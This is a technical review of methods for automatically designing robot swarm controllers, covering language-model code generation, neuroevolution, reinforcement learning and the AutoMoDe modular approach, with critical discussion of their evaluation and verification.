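GenSwarm, a system from Westlake University and partners, automates the trial-and-error loop. A user describes the task in ordinary language. A language model extracts constraints from the description, such as a minimum distance between robots, then lists the functions the robots will need, writes them, and checks each against the constraints. The system runs the program in simulation, and another model analyzes video of the run and suggests corrections, as can a person. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenSwarm*, report that writing the code took about six minutes and loading it onto the real robots another two.

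GenSwarm succeeded in 81% of 1,000 simulated trials across ten tasks. Each trial generated a new program from the user's instruction, so this figure measures how often a newly written program works. For deployment, it is more useful to know how often a program that has already worked will work again, which the figure does not measure.

The criteria for success were also loose. Four of the ten instructions require the robots to avoid collisions or keep a minimum distance, but none of the success formulas counts collisions. The aggregation task counted as solved if every robot was within 1 m of another robot, so a swarm scattered in pairs across the arena would pass.

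GenSwarm succeeded in 74% to 78% of trials when the instruction explained how the robots should act, but in only 56% or 57% when it gave just the goal or a loose description. Ji and colleagues used the most successful wording, which includes both the goal and how to reach it, in all their other tests. The person writing the prompt therefore still did much of the work of translating the desired group behaviour into actions for individual robots. Expert controllers, including the classic Boids flocking rules, also scored higher on average than GenSwarm, although its best programs matched them in some cases.

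Having a model review videos of the swarm added little to GenSwarm's success rate. On six tasks, GenSwarm succeeded in 74% of trials with the video model and 71% without it, a difference that could easily be chance with 600 trials each. In *LLM2Swarm*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) showed ChatGPT-4o a video of robots moving at random and asked whether it was successful flocking, and the model answered yes. Current models may well be better at judging such videos than these 2024 ones, but a designer should test them on videos of known failures before relying on them.

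LLM2Swarm checks a generated controller in three steps. The ARGoS simulator catches errors that stop the code from running, a person watches the behaviour and describes what is wrong, and a language model looks for security flaws. Its only demonstration of controller writing, run in simulation, was a swarm that gathers in the centre of the arena and disperses after 150 time steps. Ji and colleagues later ran LLM2Swarm on their six tasks and it succeeded in 40% of trials, but they were comparing it with a rival system they had built.

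In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich, 2025), the robots request new code during the mission. They start without any code for avoiding obstacles. When they get stuck, a temporary lead robot sends its sensor data to an external language model with a general request for help, and passes the program it receives to the others. The robots form a hierarchy under the leader, so the model can write instructions for the whole formation, which largely avoids the problem of deriving one robot's rule from the group's behaviour. The method was tested on physical robots in one demonstration, with four ground robots, two tethered aerial robots and two obstacles. In simulation, with 34 robots and 15 obstacles, 17 of 20 trials (85%) succeeded, but with so few trials the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

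The newest tests on real robots are in *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, September 2026). An operator demonstrates hand gestures and says what the robots should do in response, and a language model writes state machines that carry this out. Of 270 generated programs, 91.4% produced target positions for the robots that were sufficiently similar to those from 15 hand-made programs. The figure fell to about 69% for creating new shapes from less detailed requests. All 18 simulated missions with 50 robots succeeded, but a person steered throughout. With noise added to the wheels, one operator needed 205 gestures for a task that had taken 26 without it. In two demonstrations on real e-pucks, with four and six robots, a base station tracked the robots from outside and sent them motor commands. These demonstrations are evidence that generated code can drive real robots, but not that it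 can produce a working swarm without a commander.

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) restricts the language model to arranging approved actions and conditions into a behaviour tree, a controller whose branches are checked in order to decide what to do next. A separate program rejects anything else. After extra training on 2,063 examples, the model produced well-formed trees made only of permitted parts in 72% of cases without an example in the prompt and in 98% with two. A tree that sends every robot away from the target would meet this standard, and Majeed and Majid state that the system does not prove safety while the robots are running.

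### What readable code is worth here

Ji and colleagues write that the white-box nature of the generated code ensures "strong reproducibility and interpretability". The claim of reproducibility is reasonable for a saved program, since anyone can run the same code again. Generating the program is less reproducible, because the same instruction can produce a working program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. The 2025 preprint of *GenSwarm* states that even detailed instructions cannot guarantee success every time.

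Even short, hand-written rules that are easy to interpret can leave the group hard to predict, as the Alpha algorithm shows. Besides having readable code, a careful human designer has watched the rule fail and knows which line fixed which fault. A generated program comes without that experience. Strobel and colleagues point out that language models are typically not trained to reason about how individual behaviour leads to collective outcomes, so the group may do something unexpected even though each function looks sensible.

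In all three failed trials of Zhu and colleagues, the language model removed the mechanism for detecting stuck robots from the program, and the swarm went on without some of its members. A reviewer who read only the new obstacle-avoidance rules could have found them sound and missed the deletion. Comparing the new program line by line with the old one would have exposed it. Zhu and colleagues suggest separating the code the model is allowed to change from the code it is not.

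Generated controllers can be trusted as much as hand-written ones if they pass the same tests, but so far they have been put through few of them. The studies above mostly measured whether new programs ran, resembled a reference or succeeded in simulation. None reports applying a model checker to a generated controller. Ji and colleagues added measurement noise on real robots and found that performance declined gradually, but those robots received their positions from a motion-capture system instead of their own sensors. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a paper on drones that take spoken or written orders, lists fixed generated code that does not respond to live feedback as a limitation of one earlier system. For anyone who has to approve a controller, fixed code is an advantage, because the drones fly with the same program that passed the tests.

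Strobel and colleagues note that humans cannot directly verify code written during a mission. This would be a serious objection to using such code in an armed swarm. As a compromise, they suggest writing a controller template beforehand and allowing only a limited set of parameters to change during deployment. If the template had four such parameters with 21 possible values each, engineers could do as Gauci and colleagues did and simulate all 194,481 versions before deployment.

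## Evolving or training a neural network controller

An engineer can simulate every version of a four-number controller. With 50 numbers and 21 possible values for each, there would be about $10^{66}$ versions, so an optimiser can try only a tiny fraction of them. Neural network controllers have as many possible versions or more. The designer chooses the inputs, the outputs and usually the layout of the network, and the optimiser sets the weights, which determine how strongly each input affects each output. The designer doesn't have to work out what a single robot should do, the step at which many manual designers fail. Neuroevolution searches for the weights with an evolutionary algorithm. The main alternative is reinforcement learning.

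### EvoStick step by step

EvoStick is a deliberately plain neuroevolution method that IRIDIA introduced in 2014 as a yardstick for AutoMoDe. Francesca and colleagues give all its settings. The network has 24 inputs: the e-puck's 19 proximity, light and ground readings, and five numbers from the range-and-bearing board. Every input connects directly to both wheels. The speed of the left wheel is

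$$v_L = f\Big(b_L + \sum_{i=1}^{24} w_{L,i}\,x_i\Big),$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_{L,i}$ are their weights, $b_L$ is a constant, and $f$ converts the sum into a speed the wheel can reach. The right wheel has its own set, which makes 2 × 25 = 50 numbers, each between −5 and 5. For example, a positive weight from a left-hand proximity sensor to the left wheel speeds that wheel up when there is an obstacle on the left, so the robot turns right, away from it.

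The search for the 50 numbers goes as follows:

1. Generate 100 networks with random weights.
2. Put each network on all the robots of a simulated swarm, run the mission ten times, and average the scores.
3. Keep the best 20 networks unchanged.
4. Fill the other 80 places with mutated copies of those 20. A mutation adds a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
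5. Go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, evaluate the final population again and choose the network with the highest average.

One generation takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 simulations, so a budget of 200,000 allows 200 generations, or slightly fewer if the final evaluation comes out of the same budget. With two-minute missions, 200,000 simulations amount to about nine months of simulated time. Francesca and colleagues ran them on a cluster of 400 processor cores in about 2 hours and 20 minutes. That is roughly 17 seconds per simulation on one core, so a desktop computer with 16 equally fast cores would need about two and a half days.

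The winner's score is likely to be too high. Suppose that all 100 networks are equally good, and that the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. Averages over ten runs then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the best of the 100 will look about 4 points better than it is, just by luck. The final evaluation has the same problem, because it also selects the network with the highest average. New simulations of the chosen network would give a score without this bias.

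### What CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT change

EvoStick's mutations are as large in the last generation as in the first. Every copy of a good network has all 50 of its weights changed, typically by about 1, even when the network needs only a small correction. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) adjusts the size and direction of its changes as it runs. It replaces the list of surviving networks with a probability distribution, which has a central value for each weight and a matrix describing how widely to vary each weight and which weights to vary together. For 50 weights, the matrix has 1,275 distinct entries. In each generation, the algorithm draws new networks from this distribution, scores them, shifts the centre towards the better ones and reshapes the matrix. If good networks tend to have two particular weights high at the same time, CMA-ES starts raising them together,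 whereas EvoStick can find the combination only by chance.

xNES (exponential natural evolution strategies) is closely related. It derives all its updates from a single principle, whereas CMA-ES combines several rules. NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) also changes the wiring. Its mutations can add nodes and connections, and it groups similar networks into species, so that a newly wired network competes mostly with its own kind while its weights improve. Some versions allow connections that loop back, which gives the network a memory.

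Hasselmann and colleagues ran each of these methods ten times on five missions, with 200,000 simulations per design. They also tried CMA-ES and xNES on networks with a hidden layer, a set of nodes between the inputs and the wheels, which raises the number of weights from 50 to 353. None of the advanced methods performed meaningfully better than EvoStick, even in simulation, and all of them did much worse on real robots than in simulation. For missions of this difficulty, a user has little reason to start with the most complex optimiser.

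### Rewards at every step

EvoStick receives a single score for the thousands of decisions that the robots make in a run, so it does not find out which of them helped. Reinforcement learning gives a reward after each step. In its gradient-based forms, the network outputs a probability for each possible action, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t).$$

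Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the robot takes action $a_t$ after observing $o_t$, $A_t$ is how much better the outcome was than expected, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change every weight at once, so these methods can train much larger networks than evolution usually can. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular version, also limits how far one update may change the network.

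Learning gets harder with many robots because each robot's surroundings include other robots that are learning too. An action that worked earlier in training may fail once the others have changed. Two common remedies use information that is available only during training. All robots can share one set of weights and pool their experience. A second network, the critic, can also estimate the expected reward from the state of the whole simulated arena, including every robot's position. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each robot relies on its own sensors.

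*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its simulated robots explore a corridor using only a camera. One network compresses each image from 12,288 numbers to 32, and a second, with 3,704 weights, chooses between driving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. The second network first learned from labelled images how a single robot should avoid obstacles. In the swarm stage, each robot earned 5 points for every step forward and 0.5 for a turn, and lost 1 for stopping and 10 for a collision. This stage used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients, with the total reward over a run as the score.

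Díez and Aznar tried two evolutionary algorithms: CMA-ES and the simpler cross-entropy method, which varies each weight independently. In 100 test runs with four robots, the cross-entropy controller visited an average of 20.4 of the corridor's 22 sectors, and the CMA-ES controller visited 19.4. A hand-designed rule using a laser scanner reached 20.9. When Díez and Aznar changed the tests so that a collision stopped a robot for good, the cross-entropy controller fell to 11.5 sectors and the CMA-ES controller to 13.6. The cross-entropy controller had been driving forward aggressively, a strategy that depended on robots being able to recover from collisions. These figures compare only one final controller from each algorithm, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms. Díez and Aznar also argue that evolution suits such limited robots better than gradient methods do, but they did not test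 a gradient method. All of their tests were in simulation.

Others have put gradient-trained controllers on real robots. Díez and Aznar report that in 2021 Batra and colleagues used PPO to train drones to fly in formation and avoid moving obstacles, and that the behaviour carried over to several small real drones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained controllers for a competitive game and a cooperative task and ran both on physical robot cars. *IDEA* (2026) describes a way to run simulation-trained navigation controllers on physical robots without retraining. Work on combat is further from deployment. In 2018, Fan and colleagues evolved controllers for low-cost drones to attack a defended base and fight another team of drones, but only in simulation.

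### A team that steers by interference

The best argument for these methods is that they find strategies a designer would probably never consider. *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots* (Quinn, Smith and colleagues, 2003) describes three identical robots, each about 17 cm square, that had to move one metre as a group without colliding or losing one another. They started in random positions and had only four infrared sensors each. Each sensor sends out a beam and measures its reflection, which works up to about 18 cm. It also picks up other robots' beams directly, from up to 30 cm away, and cannot distinguish them from reflections. The best evolved team relied almost exclusively on this interference to stay together, although most engineers would treat it as a fault and filter it out.

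Quinn and colleagues worked out how the team organises itself. A robot with nothing in view drives in small clockwise circles, and it turns towards anything its front sensors detect. When two robots come face to face, they stay there, swinging from side to side while each keeps the other in its beams. The third robot then approaches one of them from behind. Its beams hit that robot's rear sensors, so that robot moves forward and its partner backs away. The three set off in a line at just over 1 cm per second, with the leader driving in reverse.

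The researchers tested the roles by interfering with the line. When they removed the rear robot, the other two held their positions but stopped travelling. When they turned the middle robot around, the team drove off in the opposite direction and the leader became the rear robot. The roles therefore came from the robots' positions, not from anything stored in their networks. Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi's *Evolving mobile robots able to display collective behaviour* reports a similar division of labour among simulated robots that had identical controllers and gathered and moved towards a light.

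Quinn's three robots stopped when they reached a wall, because they had evolved in an empty space. After about 700 more generations in a walled arena, they could get away from walls. The middle robot breaks away from the leader after some time, usually more than 20 seconds, and turns to face the rear robot, and the line leaves in the other direction. A U-turn would have brought all three up against the wall, which they cannot easily tell from another robot.

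The best controller completed 100 out of 100 trials on the real robots, although a host computer ran the three networks and exchanged data with the robots by radio. One evolutionary run needed between 9 and 25 million simulated trials (50 networks, 60 to 100 trials for each, over 3,000 to 5,000 generations), compared with 200,000 for EvoStick. The team could run this many because its simulator was crude and fast. It also abandoned four of its ten evolutionary runs early because they looked unpromising, so people partly steered the search. Quinn and colleagues warn against grand claims from a single experiment.

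### Why 50 weights are hard to read

Anyone can calculate both wheel speeds of a single EvoStick robot at a single moment by putting its 24 readings into the formula. But those speeds change where the robot is a moment later, which changes what it and its neighbours detect. The neighbours' reactions then change the robot's own readings. Quinn and colleagues describe many such chains running at once, in which robot A affects B, B affects C, and C affects A again.

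Suppose that one weight speeds up the left wheel when more neighbours are in range. A robot in a crowd then curves more sharply to the right. If the curve is tight enough, the robot circles inside the crowd and the cluster grows, but if it is a little wider, the robot leaves and the cluster breaks up. The outcome depends on the other 49 parameters, the number of robots and the size of the arena, so nobody can label this weight "gathers" or "disperses".

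EvoStick's network has no memory, so in foraging it cannot contain an instruction to return to the nest after finding food. A robot that has just visited the food and one that has not can have identical sensor readings on the grey floor, and the network must then set the same speeds for both. The strategy therefore has to come from the shape of the route, for example a loop that passes over both food and nest. Hasselmann and colleagues saw simulated robots following orderly circular paths, and the lack of memory may well be the reason.

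Comparing the weights of two networks does not help much either, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. In the 2021 experiments, four of the inputs measured the neighbour vector $V$ along four diagonal directions. Inputs for opposite directions have the same size but opposite signs, so weights of 3 and 1 on such a pair have the same effect as weights of 2 and 0. A hidden layer makes the problem worse, because its 13 working nodes can be reordered in more than six billion ways without changing the behaviour.

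Patient analysis can sometimes overcome this. In *Self-Organising Sync in a Robotic Swarm*, Trianni and Nolfi (2009) evolved robots that synchronise their periodic movements, then analysed the robots and their surroundings as one dynamical system. This revealed the mechanism behind the synchronisation and let them predict how well it would work in groups of other sizes. However, synchronisation is a very simple collective behaviour, and a method meant to produce several controllers a day leaves no time for such a study.

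### Inputs, network size, noise and budget

The user of these methods does not write the robot's rule but still makes several choices that can ruin it.

If the inputs lack something the mission requires, scores level off early and further evolution or training does not raise them. A subtler mistake may show only when conditions change. Trianni and Nolfi (2011) report in *Engineering the Evolution of Self-Organising Behaviours in Swarm Robotics* that arbitrary choices in how their robots communicated kept the evolved synchronisation from working in large groups. After they changed the communication system, evolution produced controllers that scaled. A user can catch such faults by simulating the finished controller with several times as many robots. Too many inputs are also a problem. Connecting every number in one of Díez and Aznar's camera images directly to two wheels would take more than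 24,000 weights, so they compressed the images first.

A network can be too small for the mission. A network without a hidden layer only adds up its inputs, so if it steers towards the light on a white floor, it cannot steer away from it on a black one. The floor reading can outweigh the effect of the light but not reverse it. A robot with this problem reacts to a cue in the same way everywhere, however long the search continues. A larger network removes this limit, but the search then has more weights to get right and more freedom to exploit quirks of the simulator. Some users therefore penalise large weights, but they then have to choose the strength of the penalty. In testing, Díez and Aznar's CMA-ES controllers earned average rewards of 1,196 with a light penalty, 4,588 with a medium one and 890 with a heavy one.

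Noise in the simulator is meant to prevent a controller from depending on exact sensor readings or wheel speeds. Quinn and colleagues varied the sensor angles, the response of the wheels and the strength of the interference from trial to trial. With too little variation, a controller may fail as soon as conditions differ slightly from those in training, and this can't be predicted from its score. Díez and Aznar's two controllers scored within one sector of each other on clean images. With 15% noise added, the cross-entropy controller still visited 20.0 sectors, while the CMA-ES controller dropped to 9.8, and some of its robots turned on the spot. Adding noise to each sensor in turn is an easy way to test for this problem. With too much variation, the search may not find a controller that copes with all of it, and the best one found usually works but occasionally fails badly. In Quinn's six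 completed evolutionary runs, the best controllers all had a perfect median score of 100, but their averages ranged from 99.7 down to 89.8. The three with the lowest averages did noticeably worse on real robots than the other three.

The simulation budget is split between generations and simulation runs per network. With one run per network instead of ten, EvoStick could run for 2,000 generations, but it would often keep lucky networks and discard good ones. Díez and Aznar used a single run per candidate to save computing time and acknowledge that this made training unstable. Their training graphs show only the best result so far, which can never fall, so readers cannot see how unstable it was. It is better to plot the raw scores and to simulate the winner again a few hundred times. If its average is far below its score during the search, the search was rewarding luck. The whole search is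 also worth repeating. Quinn's evolutionary runs produced teams that behaved in clearly different ways, and although every run recorded a best score above 95, two of the six winners averaged only 93 and 90 over 5,000 fresh trials.

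## Assembling a controller from ready-made behaviours

EvoStick starts from bare connections between sensors and wheels, so even wall avoidance has to evolve from scratch. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) gave their optimiser larger parts. In AutoMoDe (automatic modular design), people write a few simple behaviours and a few conditions for switching between them, without a particular mission in mind. For each mission, the optimiser then selects some of these modules, connects them and tunes their parameters.

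Vanilla, the first method of this kind, and Chocolate, which followed in 2015, both produce probabilistic finite-state machines. Such a controller runs one behaviour at a time and switches when a condition is met, sometimes at random. The two methods use the same twelve modules and differ only in the optimiser.

### Six behaviours and six conditions

The modules work on the e-puck's reference model. Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, define them as follows:

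| Module | Effect | Numbers to tune |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviours** | | |
| Exploration | drive straight; at an obstacle, turn on the spot for a random number of updates, at most $\tau$ | $\tau$, 0 to 100 |
| Stop | stand still | none |
| Phototaxis | drive towards the light | none |
| Anti-phototaxis | drive away from the light | none |
| Attraction | drive towards neighbours, along $\alpha V$ | $\alpha$, 1 to 5 |
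| Repulsion | drive away from neighbours, along $-\alpha V$ | $\alpha$, 1 to 5 |
| **Conditions** | | |
| Black floor | on black, true with probability $\beta$ | $\beta$, 0 to 1 |
| Grey floor | on grey, true with probability $\beta$ | $\beta$, 0 to 1 |
| White floor | on white, true with probability $\beta$ | $\beta$, 0 to 1 |
| Neighbour count | true with probability $z(n)$ | $\eta$, 0 to 20; $\xi$, 0 to 10 |
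| Inverted neighbour count | true with probability $1-z(n)$ | $\eta$, 0 to 20; $\xi$, 0 to 10 |
| Fixed probability | true with probability $\beta$ | $\beta$, 0 to 1 |

Every behaviour except *stop* includes obstacle avoidance. If a robot is meant to react to the light or to its neighbours but does not detect them, it drives straight ahead.

The neighbour-count conditions use the formula

$$z(n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\eta(\xi-n)}},$$

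where $n$ is the number of robots in range. The probability is one half when $n=\xi$, and $\eta$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\xi=3$ and $\eta=2$, the condition is true 2% of the time with one neighbour, 12% with two, 50% with three and 88% with four.

These probabilities are easy to misread because they apply at every update, ten times a second. A robot with a 12% chance of leaving a state at each update stays in it for less than a second on average. An average stay of ten seconds requires a 1% chance.

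### How the state machine runs

Each state has one behaviour. Each transition out of a state has one condition and leads to another state. Exactly one state is active at a time, and every 100 milliseconds the robot goes through the same steps:

1. It executes the behaviour of the active state, which sets the wheel speeds.
2. It evaluates the conditions on all transitions out of that state.
3. If none is true, the state stays active. If one or more are true, the robot picks one of them at random, and the state it leads to becomes active for the next update.

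A machine may have up to four states, each with up to four outgoing transitions. The same behaviour can appear in several states with different parameter values.

Francesca and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the robot drives towards its neighbours, and it switches to the second, stop, when the floor is black. It leaves the stop state if the floor is grey, and otherwise with a probability of 0.25 at each update. On a black patch, a stop therefore lasts four updates on average. The robot then drives towards its neighbours for one update, detects the black floor and stops again. It is moving about a fifth of the time it spends on the patch, although a quick reading of the rules suggests that the robots gather there and stay still.

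The active state also serves as a memory, which EvoStick's network lacks. With most of the machines that Chocolate produced for Ligot and colleagues' foraging task, the robots explore until they reach black floor, which marks food, and then drive towards the light behind the nest. With three of the ten machines, the robots also always leave the nest as soon as they enter it, so they don't waste time searching there.

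### Racing the candidates

EvoStick simulates every candidate ten times, whereas F-Race, the optimiser in Vanilla, drops poor candidates early. F-Race draws a set of random state machines and simulates them all on the same test case (one starting arrangement of the robots), then on a second case, and so on. It ranks the candidates by score within each case and uses a Friedman test to compare the ranks across cases. It stops testing any candidate that is significantly worse than another. The race ends when only one candidate is left or the budget runs out.

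Suppose F-Race starts with 100 candidates and 1,000 simulations, enough to test each candidate on ten cases. If it eliminates 60 candidates after five cases, it has used 500 simulations. The other 500 are enough to test each of the remaining 40 on 12 more cases, so the candidates that are hardest to tell apart get the most testing.

F-Race can only choose among the machines it drew at the start, not improve them. Vanilla and Chocolate use irace, a software package that by default first applies the test after five cases. At that setting, 200,000 simulations cover at most 40,000 random machines. People who assembled the same modules by hand did better than Vanilla, so Francesca and colleagues concluded that the optimiser was Vanilla's weak part.

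Chocolate instead uses Iterated F-Race, an extension that Balaprakash, Birattari and Stützle (2007) set out in *Improvement Strategies for the F-Race algorithm*. After the first race, the algorithm draws new candidates that resemble the survivors, races them, and repeats this until it has used its allotted evaluations. *An Analysis of Parameters of irace* describes how it draws them. For a number such as $\beta$, it samples from a bell curve centred on a good candidate's value and cut off at the permitted limits. For a choice such as which behaviour to use, it samples from a table of probabilities. After each race, it shifts both distributions towards the best candidates found. Across five missions with 20 real e-pucks, Chocolate performed significantly better than Vanilla, which differs from it only in the optimiser.

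Vanilla's earlier advantage over EvoStick on real robots, however, must come from its modules and the way it combines them, not from its optimiser. An online supplement, *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012), describes a test in which F-Race set the weights of EvoStick's neural network. Both in simulation and on the robots, the resulting controllers performed about as well as EvoStick's in aggregation and somewhat worse in foraging.

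### Counting the possible machines

Consider machines with four states. A transition has one of six conditions and one of three destinations, since it may not lead back to its own state, which makes 18 possibilities. A state has one of six behaviours and between zero and four transitions. If the order of the transitions counts, a state can take

$$6\times(1+18+18^2+18^3+18^4)=666{,}906$$

forms, and four states give about $2\times10^{23}$ structures. This is before the optimiser sets any numbers, of which the largest machines have 36.

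Ligot and colleagues put the size of the space on the order of $|\mathcal{B}|^4|\mathcal{C}|^{16}$, where $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of behaviours and $|\mathcal{C}|$ the number of conditions. With six of each, this is about $3.7\times10^{15}$. The formula covers the choice of modules but not where the 16 transitions lead, which multiplies the total by $3^{16}$, or about 43 million.

The larger figure counts many machines more than once. The robot picks at random among the conditions that are true, so the order of the transitions makes no difference. Ignoring the order leaves 43,890 possible forms for each state and about $3.7\times10^{18}$ machines. Renumbering the three states other than the starting one doesn't change the machine either, which leaves roughly $6\times10^{17}$. Kuckling, Stützle and Birattari (2020) discuss this ambiguity in *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular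 design of robot swarms*. They add that machines that differ only slightly in one number will probably perform almost identically, so it is unclear whether to count them separately.

On any of these counts, 200,000 simulations can test only a tiny fraction of the possible structures. Even with the lowest count for four-state machines, there are three trillion structures for every simulation. Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, write that AutoMoDe limits the size of the design space. This is true of the behaviour the controllers can express, because each controller does one of only six things at every update, but it does not mean that the optimiser can try most of the options.

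The budget matters more for some missions than for others. Ligot and colleagues had Chocolate design 20 foraging controllers at each of six budgets and tested them in simulation. With budgets of 5,000 simulations or fewer, the controllers did no better than robots wandering at random. Performance improved significantly at 10,000 simulations and again at 50,000 and 200,000, so the search had probably not found the best foraging controllers even at 200,000.

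### A simpler optimiser

Kuckling and colleagues tried iterative improvement (hill climbing). The optimiser makes one random change to a state machine, keeps the change if the average score rises, and repeats. It can make eleven kinds of change, including adding or removing a state, redirecting a transition, swapping one behaviour for another and altering one number. Kuckling and colleagues proved that a series of these changes can turn any valid machine into any other.

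The optimiser compares machines on ten starting arrangements, and replaces two of them for each comparison so that the machine does not become tailored to a fixed set. Each comparison takes twelve simulations, ten for the new machine and two for the old one on the new arrangements, so a budget of 50,000 simulations allows about 4,200 attempted changes.

This was enough to beat Chocolate on three of four missions with 20 simulated e-pucks. The starting point of the search made little difference, whether it was a machine that only stands still, a random one, or a Chocolate design made with half the budget. In foraging, hill climbing produced robots that leave the nest by driving away from the light, which gets them out quickly and turns them back towards the food. Chocolate's designs did not use this behaviour. On the fourth mission, which involved a shelter with walls on three sides, a larger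 budget did not help most methods, and most of the robots stayed outside.

The search can apparently find good machines among $10^{17}$ or more in a few thousand small steps, which suggests that the score usually changes gradually from one machine to the next. Kuckling and colleagues saw no sign of the search getting stuck at poor solutions, though they did not analyse this directly.

The better scores may not carry over to real robots. Kuckling and colleagues also tested the controllers in pseudo-reality, a second simulation with much noisier light sensors and noisier wheels. The hill-climbed machines lost more of their score there than Chocolate's, although less than EvoStick's networks. Kuckling and colleagues suspect that hill climbing fitted its machines too closely to the first simulation. They did not test any controllers on physical robots, so replacing Chocolate's optimiser would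 be premature.

### Building a new AutoMoDe method

Vanilla and Chocolate are two instances of a general recipe. According to Salman and colleagues, anyone who wants to build another has to:

1. select a robot that suits the class of missions;
2. write the behaviours and conditions for it;
3. specify the architecture that will hold them, such as a state machine;
4. select a simulator;
5. choose an optimiser.

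Most later methods in the family change the robot's abilities and therefore the modules. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* examines robots that can exchange one bit of information. TuttiFrutti works with robots that display and detect colours. *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024) presents Pistacchio, which adapts TuttiFrutti's modules to shepherding, where some robots have to herd others. In Habanero, a method by Salman and colleagues, robots coordinate through trails. They shine ultraviolet light on a coated floor, which turns magenta, and detect the marks with a camera. The marks fade back to white in about 50 seconds. The team had to write a new software library to simulate the trails.

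Other members keep the modules but change other parts of the method. Maple assembles them into a behaviour tree, Icepop searches by simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end), and Mandarina handles several scores separately. *Concurrent design of control software and configuration of hardware for robot swarms* introduced Waffle, which uses Chocolate's modules but also chooses the robots' hardware and how many robots to deploy. *SwarmCoDe* (2026) aims to design hardware and software together for swarms whose robots differ from one another.

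Bozhinoski and Birattari created a language in which a user states rewards and penalties for robots being in a given region at a given time. Their software turns these into the objective function and simulated arena that Chocolate uses to design the controller.

All the AutoMoDe methods named here produce controllers for versions of the e-puck. Iterated F-Race remains the usual optimiser. In 2024, Salman and colleagues still called Chocolate the state of the art among AutoMoDe methods.

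### Are the modules verified?

It would be an overstatement to tell someone approving a controller that the twelve modules of Vanilla and Chocolate are verified. People wrote the modules by hand, once, and *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* stresses that users should not modify them for a mission. Because the same modules are reused, any faults have many chances to be noticed. In the 2015 experiments, 250 of the 350 runs with 20 real e-pucks used controllers built from these modules, and later researchers kept using them.

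This considerable practical testing measured how well whole controllers performed their missions. Neither Francesca and colleagues nor Ligot and colleagues report testing each module against a written requirement or proving anything about any module.

Robots can still collide when running modules that include obstacle avoidance. An e-puck's proximity sensors detect obstacles within about 3 cm. Two robots driving straight at each other at 12 cm per second each get 2.4 cm closer between updates, so in the worst case they are about half a centimetre apart when they first react. Ligot and colleagues mention that robots sometimes tipped over in collisions during the experiments and had to be set upright. Some of those robots were running neural networks, so the modules may not be responsible for every fall.

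A proof would have to start from a precise requirement, for example that an exploring robot never turns for more than ten seconds before it tries to drive on. Engineers can use the RoboChart notation to model and verify robot controllers as state machines, and *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (2017) deals with the step from formal models to working code. Any such proof also depends on assumptions about the sensors. Francesca and colleagues describe the range-and-bearing board as imprecise and sensitive to battery level and lighting, so a proof that attraction steers a robot towards its neighbours would hold only to the extent that the board locates them correctly.

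A controller can fail even when every module works exactly as defined. Kuckling and colleagues require every state to have an exit if the machine has more than one state, to prevent dead ends. But if the only way out of exploration is the black-floor condition and the arena has no black patch, the robot will explore forever. A neighbour-count condition with $\xi=10$ and a steep curve may work well in a swarm of 20, but in a swarm of five it will practically never be true, because no robot can have more than four neighbours. If a grey floor triggers both the switch from phototaxis to anti-phototaxis and the switch back, a robot on grey floor will alternate between them ten times a second and make no progress.

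Ligot and colleagues found similar faults in variants of Maple. One variant permitted dead ends, and in many of its foraging designs the robots got stuck in exploration until time ran out. With another variant, the researchers built a good foraging strategy by hand, but it worked only if a condition was true with a probability of exactly 1. Slightly lower values produced a completely different and inefficient behaviour. Such small differences matter because the controller updates so often that a condition with a probability of 0.95 fails about once every two seconds.

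Some faults appear only in a group. Salman and colleagues point out that robots can saturate the floor if they all lay trails at the same time. A test with one robot could easily miss this. A supplier who advertises verified modules should be able to provide the requirement, the test or proof, and the sensor assumptions for each one. The assembled controller also needs its own evidence, from the swarm sizes and surroundings in which it will operate.

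### Missions beyond the modules

The main objection to modular design is that the modules limit which missions it can solve, as *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* explains. A neural network can in principle connect any sensor reading to any wheel speed, but Chocolate has no module for following a wall or sending a signal, and more simulation runs cannot add one. If the modules are too limited, the user has to accept poor results or develop a new method with other modules. The review describes the second option as ultimately manual design.

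In an experiment by Ligot and colleagues, twenty e-pucks had to gather on one of two black patches. In simulation, EvoStick's robots followed the edge of the arena and then turned towards others that had already found a patch, and they scored significantly better than Chocolate's.

When a modular method does badly, it can be hard to tell whether the problem is the modules or the optimiser. At the largest budget that Ligot and colleagues tried on this mission, 200,000 simulations, neither Chocolate nor Maple got more than 13 of the 20 robots onto the same patch in the median run. The modules may not allow a better controller, or the search may have missed one. One way to find out is to have a person try to assemble a better controller from the same modules, although the question remains open if the person fails too. Ligot and colleagues built a foraging strategy by hand that the optimiser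 had failed to find, so in that case the problem was the search.

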